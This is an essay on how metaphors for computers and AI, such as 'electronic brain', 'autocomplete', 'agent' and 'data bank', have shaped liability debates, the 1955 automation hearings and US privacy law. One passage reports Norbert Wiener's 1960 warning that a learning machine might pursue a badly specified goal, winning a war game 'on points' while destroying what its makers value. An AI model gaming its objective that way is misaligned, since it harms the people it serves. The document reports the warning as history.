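# How public metaphors for AI systems have steered safety debates and regulation

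## What a metaphor can do to policy, and how to test whether it did

People have explained computers and artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing them with familiar things since the 1940s, when newspapers called the first electronic computers "electronic brains". Later writers described computers as data banks, and AI systems as parrots, autocomplete, weapons, persons and agents. Lawmakers and judges used the same words while deciding which risks to consider, who should pay for a harm, and which existing laws covered a new technology. Scholars disagree about whether the words influenced those decisions or merely accompanied them.

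A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, highlighting some of its features and hiding others. Much of the modern study of metaphor starts from *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), in which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson treated metaphor as a form of reasoning. In one of their examples, English speakers talk about argument as if it were war when they attack a position, defend it, shoot down a point, and win or lose. This emphasizes the contest and leaves out what the two sides are working out together. Similarly, Stone (2026) writes in *Narrative Frames* that people who call AI development a race stress speed and give less attention to safety and ethics. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) pointed out that even the field's name is a metaphor, because it borrows the human quality of intelligence.

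An analogy is more explicit than a metaphor, because the person drawing it argues that what suits one thing suits another. For example, someone might argue that powerful AI should have international inspectors because nuclear material does. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that settles what the problem is and which remedies look natural, and a metaphor is one way to frame an issue. Researchers use the word "frame" loosely. Stone traces it from Marvin Minsky's 1975 work on representing knowledge into linguistics and media studies, where it took on different meanings, and warns that researchers sometimes claim effects for frames that were never part of the underlying theory. Anthropomorphic language describes a machine as having human traits, such as thinking, knowing or wanting. Policy attention means official activity that has a date: hearings, bills, resolutions, inquiries, budgets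 and lawmakers' public statements.

Many of the recent arguments concern large language models. Developers train these systems to predict the next piece of text, and the trained systems can then converse, write code and solve problems. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model, on 30 November 2022. The announcement was already a little anthropomorphic, as OpenAI (2022) wrote that the dialogue format let ChatGPT "admit its mistakes". Looking back on the launch in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, the senior English judge Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026) was surprised by how little thought people had given, until quite recently, to who is liable when such systems do harm.

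### One false answer, four words

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot on a shop's website how long she has to return a coat, and it answers sixty days. The shop's written policy, on another page of the same site, allows fourteen. She brings the coat back after a month, and the shop refuses a refund.

Calling a chatbot "autocomplete" implies that it merely produces likely-looking sentences, and that a customer should have known better than to treat one as a promise. This matters in law because a claim for negligent misrepresentation, meaning loss from a careless false statement, depends on whether she relied on the statement reasonably. In CBA National's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman asks whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI's advice when you know that such systems can be unreliable. But the metaphor can also count against the seller, since a shop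 that knows its machine is guessing and puts it on the help desk anyway looks careless. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that the customer has no reason to think she must fact-check a seller's own chatbot.

If a chatbot is treated as a product, its false answer becomes a defect, and the manufacturer may face strict liability, under which a claimant need not prove that anyone was careless. How much this helps the claimant depends on where she lives. The European Union has widened "product" in its liability law to include software and AI systems, as Vos explains, but English law mostly has not. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that Vos chairs, concluded in July 2026 that strict liability typically covers AI only inside a tangible product, so a chatbot on a website falls outside it.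 Legislators also wrote product liability rules mainly for injuries and damaged property, so the rules are poorly suited anywhere to a claim for the price of a coat.

Under vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior* in American law, an employer pays for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer was not careless. If the chatbot is an employee, the shop pays for its wrongs. The Taskforce rejected this reading because, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) sets out, one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI tool is not a person. A shop could still be vicariously liable for a human employee who used the tool negligently.

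"Agent" is the most ambiguous of the four. Engineers use "AI agent" for a system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal, with little or no human direction at each step. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another, the principal, and whose words can bind that principal. The customer would say that the shop put the chatbot forward to speak for it and must honour what it promised. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, bases a liability regime on this comparison, in which the human principal is liable for the damage because the AI agent cannot pay. But a business can also use the word to deny liability, by arguing that the agent is separate and responsible for its own mistakes. Air Canada tried a version of this defence for its own chatbot and failed, as Pinsent Masons reported.

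People barely notice a fifth word when they say that a chatbot "hallucinated". Novelli, Floridi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Artificial in "Artificial Intelligence"* that this term from psychopathology obscures the fact that many such errors are foreseeable results of deliberate design choices.

So far the business tends to lose under any of these descriptions, and in the examples here the choice of word changes the argument more than the result. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German case in which a medical practice's chatbot allegedly told consumers that two doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible and refused to treat the chatbot as a third party, though it allowed an appeal. The English Taskforce likewise thinks a business is likely to be liable if its chatbot harms consumers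 with false information.

### Where metaphors act

The widest account of how such words might matter comes from the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey from 2023. Maas distinguishes five stages in the life of a technology at which a metaphor or analogy can have an effect:

1. Invention. In the early 1950s Soviet campaigns against American ideas branded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, a bourgeois pseudoscience. Philosophers rejected the comparison of man and machine, computers became "tools to think with", and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. The United States, by contrast, spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on a military programme to build "machines that think".
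2. Research on the technology's effects. The comparison of software code with legal text encouraged legal scholars to study what code does in society, and not only how it works.
3. The political agenda. Campaigners who dwelt on the injuries from blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained ground for bans. The approach did less for the campaign against "killer robots".
4. The making of policy. Officials who think of AI systems as products turn to product safety rules, which can miss risks that arise during development and harms to fundamental rights.
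5. Legislation and court rulings. Plaintiffs suing the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Some critics of that claim preferred an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would make training either fair use or no concern of copyright law at all.

Maas also lists 55 analogies for AI and what each brings to a policymaker's mind. "Black box" draws attention to opacity and accountability but can hide the human decisions behind a system. "Autocomplete on steroids" and "stochastic parrot" bring up bias and the lack of true understanding. "Electronic person" raises the question of legal personhood. The comparison with nuclear weapons brings up proliferation and rivalry between states, while "the new electricity" brings up widespread use and the distribution of the gains. A committee chair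 who thinks of AI as electricity would probably call different witnesses from one who compares it to nuclear weapons.

The examples are uneven evidence that metaphors have influence. The survey reviews other people's work and does not test any of them. In the Soviet case, the hostility to American ideas that led to the metaphor's rejection could have held back the research anyway. Maas also cites the American military's habit of calling the internet "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, which supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But an institution that wants a larger role online has good reason to favour a word that presents the internet as a battlefield. Maas does not claim that metaphors always sway people, and cites an experiment in which most people favoured law-and-order responses to crime whichever metaphor they had read.

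### Interests and events

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the metaphors influenced policy. On this view, policy follows interests and events. Companies, ministries and campaigners know what they want, a scandal or a new product gives them an opening, and they pick the comparison that suits them. Lior, who argues for the agent analogy, says openly that the regulatory goal should lead to the analogy, and that choosing the principle behind an analogy is more a policy decision than a matter of resemblance. On the sceptic's view, someone who compares AI to an agent does so because they already want strict liability.

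The economist Dani Rodrik (2014), in *When Ideas Trump Interests*, describes the general form of this view as the prevailing one in models of political economy: elites and lobbies get their way at the public's expense, and ideas hardly figure. Appeals to justice or the public good are a cover. But then why bother with them, Rodrik asks. Presumably because they move some people. There is a further argument, which seems to me the stronger one to press against the sceptic, 

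in Rodrik's point that elites act on beliefs about which strategies are feasible. Give them a new idea about what is possible and the outcome can change although nobody has gained or lost power. Mukand and Rodrik (2018), in *The Political Economy of Ideas*, add that ideas and interests feed into each other. That makes the two hard to separate as causes: a company's sense of its own interest depends partly on what it thinks it is selling.

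Foreign policy analysts have debated the same question for longer. In 1965, American officials deciding on war in Vietnam compared it with Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, with the Korean War, and with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces beat the French in 1954. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that leaders use such comparisons both to justify policies and to process information and reach decisions. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* is more skeptical, arguing that people who use historical analogies are typically motivated reasoners already.

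The same analogy can justify one decision and shape another. Before and after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials compared the country with Germany after 1945. Critics say the comparison was used to justify a decision already made, and they may well be right about the invasion itself. But the occupiers also modelled their purge of the Baath party on post-war Germany, so the analogy could have had a large effect on the occupation even if it had none on the decision to invade. Even an analogy used only as justification can affect public opinion. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) found in experiments that analogies raise public confidence in leaders' decisions.

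### Four questions for each case

Telling influence from decoration takes at least four pieces of information:

1. When did the metaphor become common? The date when someone coined it matters less than the date when journalists, experts or officials used it routinely.
2. When did official attention rise?
3. What else happened in between? Accidents, leaks, product launches, elections, lobbying and the actions of rival states all belong here.
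4. Does the content of the law match the metaphor?

Dates can show whether the metaphor or the official activity came first, but not whether one influenced the other. An event like ChatGPT's launch can set off both the talk and the hearings. If journalists need a day to find a comparison and a committee needs three months to schedule witnesses, the metaphor will come first every time, even if it has no effect on the committee. Influence can also run the other way, as when a legislator who is planning a bill spreads a phrase to build support for it. And with dozens of comparisons in circulation, a historian who starts from a finished law and looks back will nearly always find one that fits.

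A metaphor that appears late can still influence a law. Hearings may begin after a scandal, and the metaphor may enter only when somebody drafts the text. The content of the law is therefore important when testing for its influence. A product launch can explain why a legislature acted in a given year, but not why it chose licences over warning labels or put a duty on developers rather than users.

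A law's content can be misleading evidence of a metaphor's influence. Legislators who already have product safety agencies and statutes may write another product law out of habit, whatever anyone calls the technology. A law's vocabulary is also a poor guide, and weaker evidence than its duties and exemptions. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* reports that researchers who studied the European Union's AI Act found mostly bland metaphors, such as journey, war and tool.

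A law can also reject a metaphor. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", though DLA Piper notes that they may still contest causation and foreseeability. The rule rejects the idea of the machine as an independent wrongdoer. To show that this metaphor motivated legislators, and not the prospect of defendants avoiding payment, a historian would need drafts, committee records or testimony in which someone gives the metaphor as a reason for the clause.

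## The electronic brain and the automation hearings, 1946 to 1966

On 14 February 1946 the US War Department announced ENIAC, an electronic computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School had built in secret. It weighed 30 tons and used more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. According to *ENIAC*, by the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin (1995), the army wanted it for firing tables, the charts gunners use to aim. About 100 people had been working these out on desk calculators. The war ended before the machine was ready, so its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. In front of reporters, the mathematician Arthur Burks had it add 5,000 numbers in a second. It then computed the path of a shell in 20 seconds, ten seconds less than the shell would have spent in the air.

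The next day the New York World-Telegram ran the headline "Magic Brain Spurs Science and Technology", and the Philadelphia Evening Bulletin described a 30-ton electronic brain that "Thinks Faster than Einstein". Some leading designers of calculating machines, including Vannevar Bush and Howard Aiken, thought ENIAC was a waste of government money. Martin sees the press event partly as an answer to these critics, and as a bid for public support for the Moore School's next machine.

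Martin studied 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. The articles are held at the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware, among documents from the lawsuit Sperry Rand v. Honeywell that include the personal papers of ENIAC's co-inventor John Mauchly. Martin worked mainly from the headlines, reasoning that they do much to shape opinion, and sorted their nouns, adjectives and verbs. The recurring nouns were "brain", "robot", "human", "calculator" and "computer", and the recurring qualities were speed, intelligence, infallibility and consciousness.

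Martin gives no totals, but by a rough count, nine of the 26 printed headlines dated 15 February call the machine a brain. That count excludes a Baltimore headline that Martin files under "brain" but that only calls the machine the "brain child" of one of its inventors. Other papers called it a robot, a "mental giant" or a mechanical Einstein, while the New York Times called it a computer and the Washington Post a calculator. The word "brain" was therefore routine within a day, though far from universal. The evidence is also limited to clippings that the parties to a lawsuit happened to keep, and Martin assumed that these represent the country's press.

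Martin also argues that this coverage shaped public attitudes for decades. In surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991, a significant number of people still agreed that computers can think like a human being, or that there is no limit to what they can do. But Martin has no survey from before February 1946 for comparison, and by 1963 Americans had also had seventeen years of films, advertisements and actual computers. The headlines may have taught people to see computers as brains, or they may have reflected what readers already half believed.

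### An old habit, and not only a journalist's

The historian of technology Aristotle Tympas favours the second explanation. Tympas writes that people had called calculating devices, even desktop calculators and slide rules, "brains" or "brainy" for decades before the 1940s. On this account, people were used to the idea of a thinking machine, so few objected when the electronic computer was described as one. The one example Tympas quotes is from 1948, when an Atlanta newspaper reported that an "electromechanical brain" at Georgia Tech had solved a power company's problem in India. The report came two years after ENIAC, but the machine was a network analyser, a type that engineers had used between the wars. If Tympas is right about the earlier decades, the headlines of 1946 continued a convention, and historians should attribute less of what came later to them.

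Martin describes a press that exaggerated and inventors who tried to correct it. Some of them did try. The War Department cautioned from the start that ENIAC did not replace creative human thinking. When a high school student wrote in about an algebra problem, Mauchly replied that a calculating machine knows only arithmetic, not algebra, and that the country would need more trained mathematicians as machines got bigger.

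The best-known objection came from Douglas Hartree, a British mathematician who had visited the Moore School to test ENIAC. In October 1946 he described it in Nature as "an Electronic Computing Machine". On 1 November The Times of London headed a story about it "An Electronic Brain". Hartree wrote in at once, and the paper printed his letter the following week as "The 'Electronic Brain': A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought". *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) describes a BBC talk that December in which he gave his reasons. Hartree allowed the new machines "a limited amount of judgement", since they could choose their next step based on an earlier result. But he argued that the programmer had to work out every possible course in advance, so the machine's independence was an illusion.

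Hartree was arguing with colleagues as much as with headline writers. On 6 November, a government press release announced "a New Automatic Brain". Three days later, Sir Charles Darwin, who ran Britain's National Physical Laboratory, told BBC listeners that the computer it was planning would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines. Admiral Lord Mountbatten was also making speeches on the subject. *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that he foresaw a "revolution of the mind" and thought scientists too inclined to disclaim responsibility for what they had invented.

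By 1951 Alan Turing, who had conceived the laboratory's machine, was defending the comparison on the radio. He said that most scientists probably regarded "mechanical brain" as "a mere newspaper stunt", and he agreed that no existing program deserved the name. But he argued that if a real brain is a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer could be a brain. Gonçalves's *Lady Lovelace's Objection* follows the dispute between Turing and Hartree from 1946 to 1951. Hartree emphasised speed of calculation and saw uses in physics, logistics, energy and warfare, while Turing expected machines to outperform people intellectually.

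American experts were also divided. *Conjoined Twins*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, points out that John von Neumann's 1945 design for EDVAC, which set the pattern for modern computers, called the logic elements "neurons", the main parts "organs" and the store "memory". Von Neumann avoided calling a computer a brain, but Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive and a leading figure in the new Association for Computing Machinery, used the word in the title of *Giant Brains* (1949), the first popular book on computers. To Berkeley, a mechanical brain was anything that handles information, moves it from one part of itself to another and has flexible control over the order of its operations. A machine that a reader could build at home from two light bulbs, some relays and a pair of paper tape readers met this definition.

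In *Imagining the thinking machine*, the media scholars Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore directly dispute Martin on this point. They surveyed some 1,240 articles in Scientific American and 600 in New Scientist from the 1950s to the mid-1970s, and read about 100 from each closely. AI researchers writing in these magazines drew the same analogies between computers and brains that Martin blames on journalists, and excused present failures by pointing to future success. The sample covers magazines for scientists and engineers, so it cannot show what the general public absorbed. It does show that members of Congress could have found experts who said computers were brains as easily as experts who denied it.

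### The campaign against the word

The companies that sold computers came to see the word "brain" as a nuisance. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes research by Charles Yood, then a doctoral student in history, who found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, an executive looks tearfully at a computer button that does the job he started in. In another, a boss tells an employee that the firm does not pay him to think because it has an electronic brain for that. Yood argues that the metaphor helped people make sense of computers but also made them anxious, because it presented the machine as a faster, more efficient thinker than they were.

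The "electronic brain" metaphor was not the only cause of the anxiety. Before buying a computer, companies sent methods engineers to ask clerks about their work, and the clerks concluded that their jobs were at risk, whatever their managers promised. Yood cites a 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study that found only nine layoffs among 2,800 employees affected by large new computers at 20 companies. But the layoff count understates the effect on jobs, because some of the companies moved staff to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant.

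According to Yood, the industry answered with a full-scale public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, to dispel the idea of the electronic brain as a destroyer of jobs. He does not say who testified, when, or to which committee. The report on the automation hearings of October 1955, the most obvious occasion, lists 27 witnesses, none of them from IBM or its rival Remington Rand. Businessmen did defend automation before other committees. Time's *The Brain Builders* reports that Harlow Curtice, the president of General Motors, did so in the spring of 1955 before a committee investigating the stock market. The same article quotes IBM's Thomas Watson Sr., who argued that every new source of power, from animals to the atom, had made human labour more valuable. It also notes that the number of office workers had risen from 5.1 million to 8.1 million in ten years. Without a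 date for the computer companies' testimony, it is unclear whether it prompted official interest in automation or came in response to it.

IBM also paid for research on public attitudes to computers. In May 1963 interviewers questioned a cross-section of 3,000 Americans for the sociologist Robert S. Lee, an IBM consultant who summarised the results in the trade magazine Datamation in December 1966. Few had ever seen a computer. Most thought of it as a beneficial tool, useful to business, science and the space programme, and many were eager to know more. Lee also found a separate undercurrent of unease, which the same person could feel alongside enthusiasm. Many people believed that a computer always gives the right answer and works as an autonomous superbrain, and had little idea how much depended on the programmer.

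Lee's analysis of the unease is the most useful evidence from the period on the effect of the brain metaphor. He wrote that the unease centered on the idea of a machine that could do what people had thought only a human mind could do, rather than on automation or job losses. The idea made people feel inferior. Unease was greatest among educated people who were most remote from computers and almost absent among those who worked with them, though people who disliked computers may have avoided such work. Lee gave no percentages for these findings, so the unease could have been large or small. His employer also had an interest in hearing that people were not chiefly afraid for their jobs. However, Lee also thought the industry itself might have encouraged some of the misconceptions.

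This finding is hard to reconcile fully with Yood's account, in which the brain stands for the destroyer of jobs. Both may be partly right, because a clerk whose work was being timed by a methods engineer had reason to worry about her job, and the national sample contained few such clerks. But if Lee was right about the general public, the metaphor itself made people worry about human standing, and Congress never held hearings on that subject.

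### Nine days in October 1955

Congressional interest in automation began with productivity. In the winter of 1954 to 1955, the Joint Committee on the Economic Report, which reviewed the President's annual economic report, decided to look into "so-called automation". It gave the job to a subcommittee under Wright Patman, a Democrat from Texas. According to the introduction to the published hearings, *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), the committee's interest had since grown week by week as newspapers, Sunday supplements and popular magazines reported new developments. The usual question in these articles was whether automation was a blessing or a curse.

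By the committee's own account, press coverage of automation, a word then too new for standard dictionaries, helped bring Congress to the subject. Talk of brains may have contributed indirectly, since some writers ran the two together. Time, for example, described hypothetical factories run entirely by "the brains", from the production line to the packing. But before then, electronic brains had been in the headlines for nine years without leading to hearings on automation. The subcommittee called its own sessions the first congressional recognition of the subject.

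The hearings took nine days, with 15 morning or afternoon sessions. The subcommittee's report, also entitled *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), lists what it wanted to find out:

1. how many workers automation might displace;
2. how it might shift the distribution of mass purchasing power;
3. who would receive the gains in productivity;
4. what it would do to the structure of business;
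5. what it would do to the volume and regularity of private investment.

Computers came into the hearings as office equipment. The subcommittee looked at data processing and office work alongside metalworking, chemicals, electronics, transport and communications. One witness defined automation as the automatic handling of parts between production processes. The subcommittee preferred a definition that covered nearly everything, from printed circuits to the machine solution of differential equations. It thought the essential element was feedback, in which sensors pass information back to an earlier part of a machine so that the machine can correct itself.

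The subcommittee's 14 findings were mostly reassuring. Employment was high, which would make adjustment less painful. No witness opposed automation, including the union leaders, who wanted retraining, relocation and severance pay for the people it displaced. New industries would provide some jobs, and the repair shops and service stations around them would provide more. Some products, such as polyethylene and the colour television tube with its hundreds of thousands of dots, could only be made by automatic production. The subcommittee expected automation to involve only a small part of the labour force directly, and listed purchasing agents, shipping clerks, salesmen, actors and bus drivers among the workers it would not affect much. It worried more about middle-aged workers with obsolete skills, and about towns such as Altoona, Pennsylvania, where the switch to diesel locomotives had left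 lasting unemployment.

The subcommittee was most disturbed by a coming shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers, which witnesses predicted almost unanimously. Vannevar Bush, who had dismissed ENIAC ten years earlier, was among those who warned of it. The subcommittee noted that the Soviet Union was graduating engineers nearly twice as fast as the United States. Congress was told to send more people to study engineering. Had it been alarmed by electronic brains, it might have asked instead whether there would be too little left for human brains to do.

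The phrase "thinking machines" appears once, in quotation marks, in the subcommittee's last finding. The subcommittee wrote that the industry that makes and boasts of such machines must not shift the problems the machines create onto government and labour. It treated the phrase as a manufacturer's boast, and the problem it had in mind was the cost of retraining.

The subcommittee's recommendations were modest. It thought the best remedy was to keep the economy prosperous, so that people who lost one job could find another. It saw no need for broad economic legislation, because the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to high employment. It asked for more secondary and higher education, help for places with chronic unemployment, a better federal employment service and better statistics. It said employers should weigh the harm to displaced workers against their savings from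 new machines, and unions should not blindly defend the status quo. The subcommittee would keep the matter under review.

The committee's questions followed almost word for word from the Employment Act, which charged it with studying employment, production and purchasing power. Unions also did much to shape the hearings. Six of the 27 witnesses came from them, including Walter Reuther, who led both the auto workers and the Congress of Industrial Organizations. That June the auto workers had won a fund from Ford to top up the unemployment pay of laid-off members. Reuther saw automation as a bargaining issue that affected his members and their income, and his view did not depend on comparing computers with brains.

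### Unemployment and the laws of the 1960s

Congress passed no law on automation in 1955, despite hearings, testimony from union witnesses and excited magazine articles. Unemployment averaged 4.4 per cent that year. It rose to 6.8 per cent in the recession of 1958 and was still 6.7 per cent in 1961. In February 1962 President Kennedy told reporters that the major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while automation was replacing men. The following month he signed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which paid to retrain unemployed workers and directed the Secretary of Labor to study the effects of automation. The new element by then was several years of high unemployment, since people had long been talking about electronic brains.

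The same concern runs through the proposals for a national commission. Senator Jacob Javits of New York introduced a resolution for one in July 1963, and its text appears in the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). The resolution calls the readjustment of displaced workers a major problem, "particularly in view of the current level of general unemployment". It lists automation as only one cause of displacement, along with the relocation of industry and shifts in demand. It proposed that a commission explore remedies including retraining, relocation, early retirement and pay during unemployment. By July 1964, when the Secretaries of Commerce and Labor testified, the subcommittee had heard about 26 witnesses and was choosing among four bills. The printed record also includes letters or statements from the national union federation, the machinists,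 the retail clerks and the office workers.

One broader clause in the resolution called for findings on the effects of technological change on communities, families, social structure and "human values". The clause concerned what change does to people, and nothing in the resolution addressed what a machine might itself do, though a commission could have read the clause as an invitation to discuss thinking machines.

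Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. Two of its 14 members, Reuther and Joseph Beirne of the communications workers, had testified in 1955. Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM was also a member, which gave the computer industry, absent from the 1955 witness list, a place on the inquiry. The commission reported early in 1966 that technology eliminates jobs but not work, and that accelerating automation had not caused the high unemployment of the preceding years. It blamed demand, which had grown too slowly to keep up with rising productivity and a growing labour force. Its proposals included public jobs for people who could not find others, a minimum income, and a national computer system for matching workers to vacancies. At the time, others in Washington were beginning to worry about computers storing personal files.

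Business economists reached a similar diagnosis but had less sympathy for the remedies. In the same 1966 issue of Datamation as Lee, Martin Gainsbrugh of the National Industrial Conference Board attributed the stubborn unemployment of the early 1960s mainly to changes in who was looking for work, and concluded that automation had contributed little. Teenagers had risen from 15 per cent of the unemployed in 1940 to nearly 25 per cent in 1964, and married women from 3 per cent to nearly 19 per cent. Economists can dispute how much of the unemployment rate this shift explains, but for the history of policy it matters more that two inquiries from different political directions blamed something other than machines, even though the commission had automation in its name.

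Unemployment had fallen to 3.8 per cent by September 1966. Congress never adopted the minimum income, and the Labor Department gradually shifted its training programmes from displaced workers to young people and the poor. Attention to automation therefore rose and fell with unemployment, but use of the brain metaphor did not. The metaphor was common in the early 1950s, when unemployment was low, and was still in use when Congress lost interest in automation. In October 1964, two months after Congress set up its commission to study jobs, Burck (1964) was still asking Fortune's readers *Will the computer outwit man?*

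Unemployment cannot explain the 1955 hearings, which took place in a boom. Union pressure and the committee's remit explain them better. There is still a case that a word had influence, but the word is "automation" rather than "electronic brain". "Automation" is a frame in the strict sense, since it presents the machine as a substitute for a worker, which makes displacement the problem and retraining the natural remedy. The 1962 act fits that frame closely. But legislators facing high unemployment had reason to pay for retraining under any name, and the 1955 subcommittee used the word so broadly that it covered technical progress in general. By February 1965 the jobs question was so familiar that Louis Rader, a vice president of General Electric, opened with it at a public discussion recorded in Caltech's *Computers and Humanity* (1965).

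### Wiener's two warnings

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave both kinds of warning. In August 1949 he wrote to Reuther that automatic machinery would soon put large numbers of factory workers out of work. Reuther replied by telegram that he was interested and wanted to talk. Six years later Reuther explained the problem to Congress.

Wiener gave the other warning in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in Science in May 1960. He observed that machines that learn can develop strategies their designers did not foresee, and pointed to a program that had learned to beat its author at draughts. Such machines also act much faster than people, who may understand what is happening only when it is too late to stop it. He concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. His most serious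 example was a machine that learns to plan nuclear war as a game. If the rules for winning do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points while destroying everything the country cares about.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the draughts program, published a refutation in Science that September. He repeated Hartree's objection to the electronic brain, arguing that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. This was a good answer to anyone who feared that computers would develop desires of their own, but it did little to answer Wiener, who feared a machine that pursued the purpose people had given it. Hartree had said on the BBC in 1951 that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking", which also fairly describes the machine in Wiener's war game.

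No congressional hearings or commission comparable to those on jobs followed Wiener's warning. The industry's correction probably contributed, because a legislator who had learned that computers only do what they are told would have seen little to investigate. But the practical reasons look more important. In 1960 the learning machine played draughts, and no accident had yet shown what Wiener meant. Displaced workers had unions, a monthly statistic and a government department, whereas nobody had yet lost anything to a machine with a badly specified purpose. Congress could vote money for retraining at once, but it had no obvious bill to write about Wiener's problem. His main example also came from defence, which the 1955 subcommittee had considered only indirectly because its interest was in civilian employment.

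## The computer as a data bank and the privacy laws, 1965 to 1974

In 1974 Congress passed a law about computers that store files, though it never passed one about thinking machines. The dispute behind the law began with a plan to make government statistics easier to use. *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013) describes how a committee of social scientists under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles studied what data the federal government held. Twenty agencies had more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. The public had paid for them, but researchers often could not find out what data existed. In April 1965 the committee proposed a national data centre that would preserve the tapes and supply scholars with totals and other results.

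The Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, hired the consultant Edgar Dunn to review the idea. In December Dunn reported that storage was the lesser problem, because researchers mainly needed to link records from different agencies. To study whether a training course raised wages, for instance, a researcher would need to match each trainee's course record with their later tax record. Matching requires keeping the names or numbers that identify people. Dunn expected the centre's staff to do the matching and release only results that identified nobody, but he wrote little about privacy.

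Supporters used a comparison too. The Legislative Reference Service, then the research office of Congress, noted that the centre was supposed to work much like the Library of Congress, and to handle statistics as the National Archives handles documents. The comparison left out the fact that the people described in these records would not be the ones reading them, which was the feature that came to matter most.

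### Dossiers and Big Brother

Opponents compared the centre to a secret file. In July 1966 a House subcommittee on invasion of privacy, led by Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat, held three days of hearings. Flow's *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022) quotes his opening complaint that "the computer neither forgives nor forgets". People in the debate were soon talking about "data banks", "dossiers" (files of everything known about one person) and "Big Brother", the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. According to Kraus, the centre's supporters could not explain how it would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. Gallagher concluded that "an economized filing system" was not worth the privacy Americans would lose.

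Newspapers were harsher. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette ran the headline "Computer as Big Brother", a New Jersey paper ran "A Giant Peeping Tom", and the Wall Street Journal called the plan an "incipient octopus". Time reported that Gallagher and others saw it as a "computerized fact vampire". A nun wrote to her congressman about the "Computer dossier data bank". In 1967 the Daughters of the American Revolution, a patriotic women's society, warned that complete dossiers could be used for blackmail.

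Most of this coverage followed the hearings. Nearly all the dated articles from 1966 that Kraus cites appeared on or after 26 July, the day the hearings opened, though the sample is skewed because Gallagher put many of them into the Congressional Record that October. Congress had already held privacy hearings on lie detectors, psychological tests and background checks before the data centre became a public issue. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* (Bushkin and Schaen, 1975) traces the Act's roots to hearings that the same House subcommittee held in 1965. So the data centre gave officials who were already investigating privacy a new target.

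In a speech to a computer conference in April 1967, Gallagher listed dangers that were more practical than those in the headlines and did not depend on a tyrannical government. He worried about errors in the data, distortion by faulty equipment, misuse by staff, misuse by people at remote terminals, and breaches of confidentiality.

Dunn admitted that his neglect of privacy had been "a gigantic oversight", but he thought the critics were confusing two kinds of system. An intelligence system exists to find out about particular people, while a statistical system uses individual records to produce totals. In 1967 the Budget Bureau retreated, saying the centre would hold only summaries and samples. Gallagher's subcommittee still recommended in August 1968 that the government postpone the project until it had fully explored technical ways to protect privacy. The government never built the centre.

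The dossier comparison probably helped to defeat the proposed data centre, since opposition continued after officials had given up the complete records that dossiers would need. But the plan had other weaknesses. The American Statistical Association supported it in principle but thought it went "too far, too fast", and a former government statistician disputed the promised savings. The centre's only support in Congress came from the Joint Economic Committee, which had held the automation hearings of 1955 under an older name. The committee needed statistics for its work on economic policy, and it continued to support the centre after a year of headlines about Big Brother.

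### From the data centre to the Privacy Act

Congress then turned from the proposed centre to the files agencies already had. A Senate subcommittee surveyed them in 1966 and counted more than three billion records on individuals, including criminal, mental health and financial records. It judged much of the information irrelevant. Another subcommittee, under Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina, later spent four years surveying federal data banks and found 858, though some agencies never answered its questions.

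In 1972 the Department of Health, Education and Welfare set up an advisory committee on the subject, chaired by the computer scientist Willis Ware. Ware (1973), in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, summarised its concern: computers concentrated personal information in one place and let people reach it from distant terminals. The HEW Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems' *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, the full report, appeared in July 1973 and proposed a code with five principles:

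1. No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
2. People must be able to find out what a record says about them and how the organisation uses it.
3. People must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
4. People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
5. Organisations must make sure that their data are reliable enough for the intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

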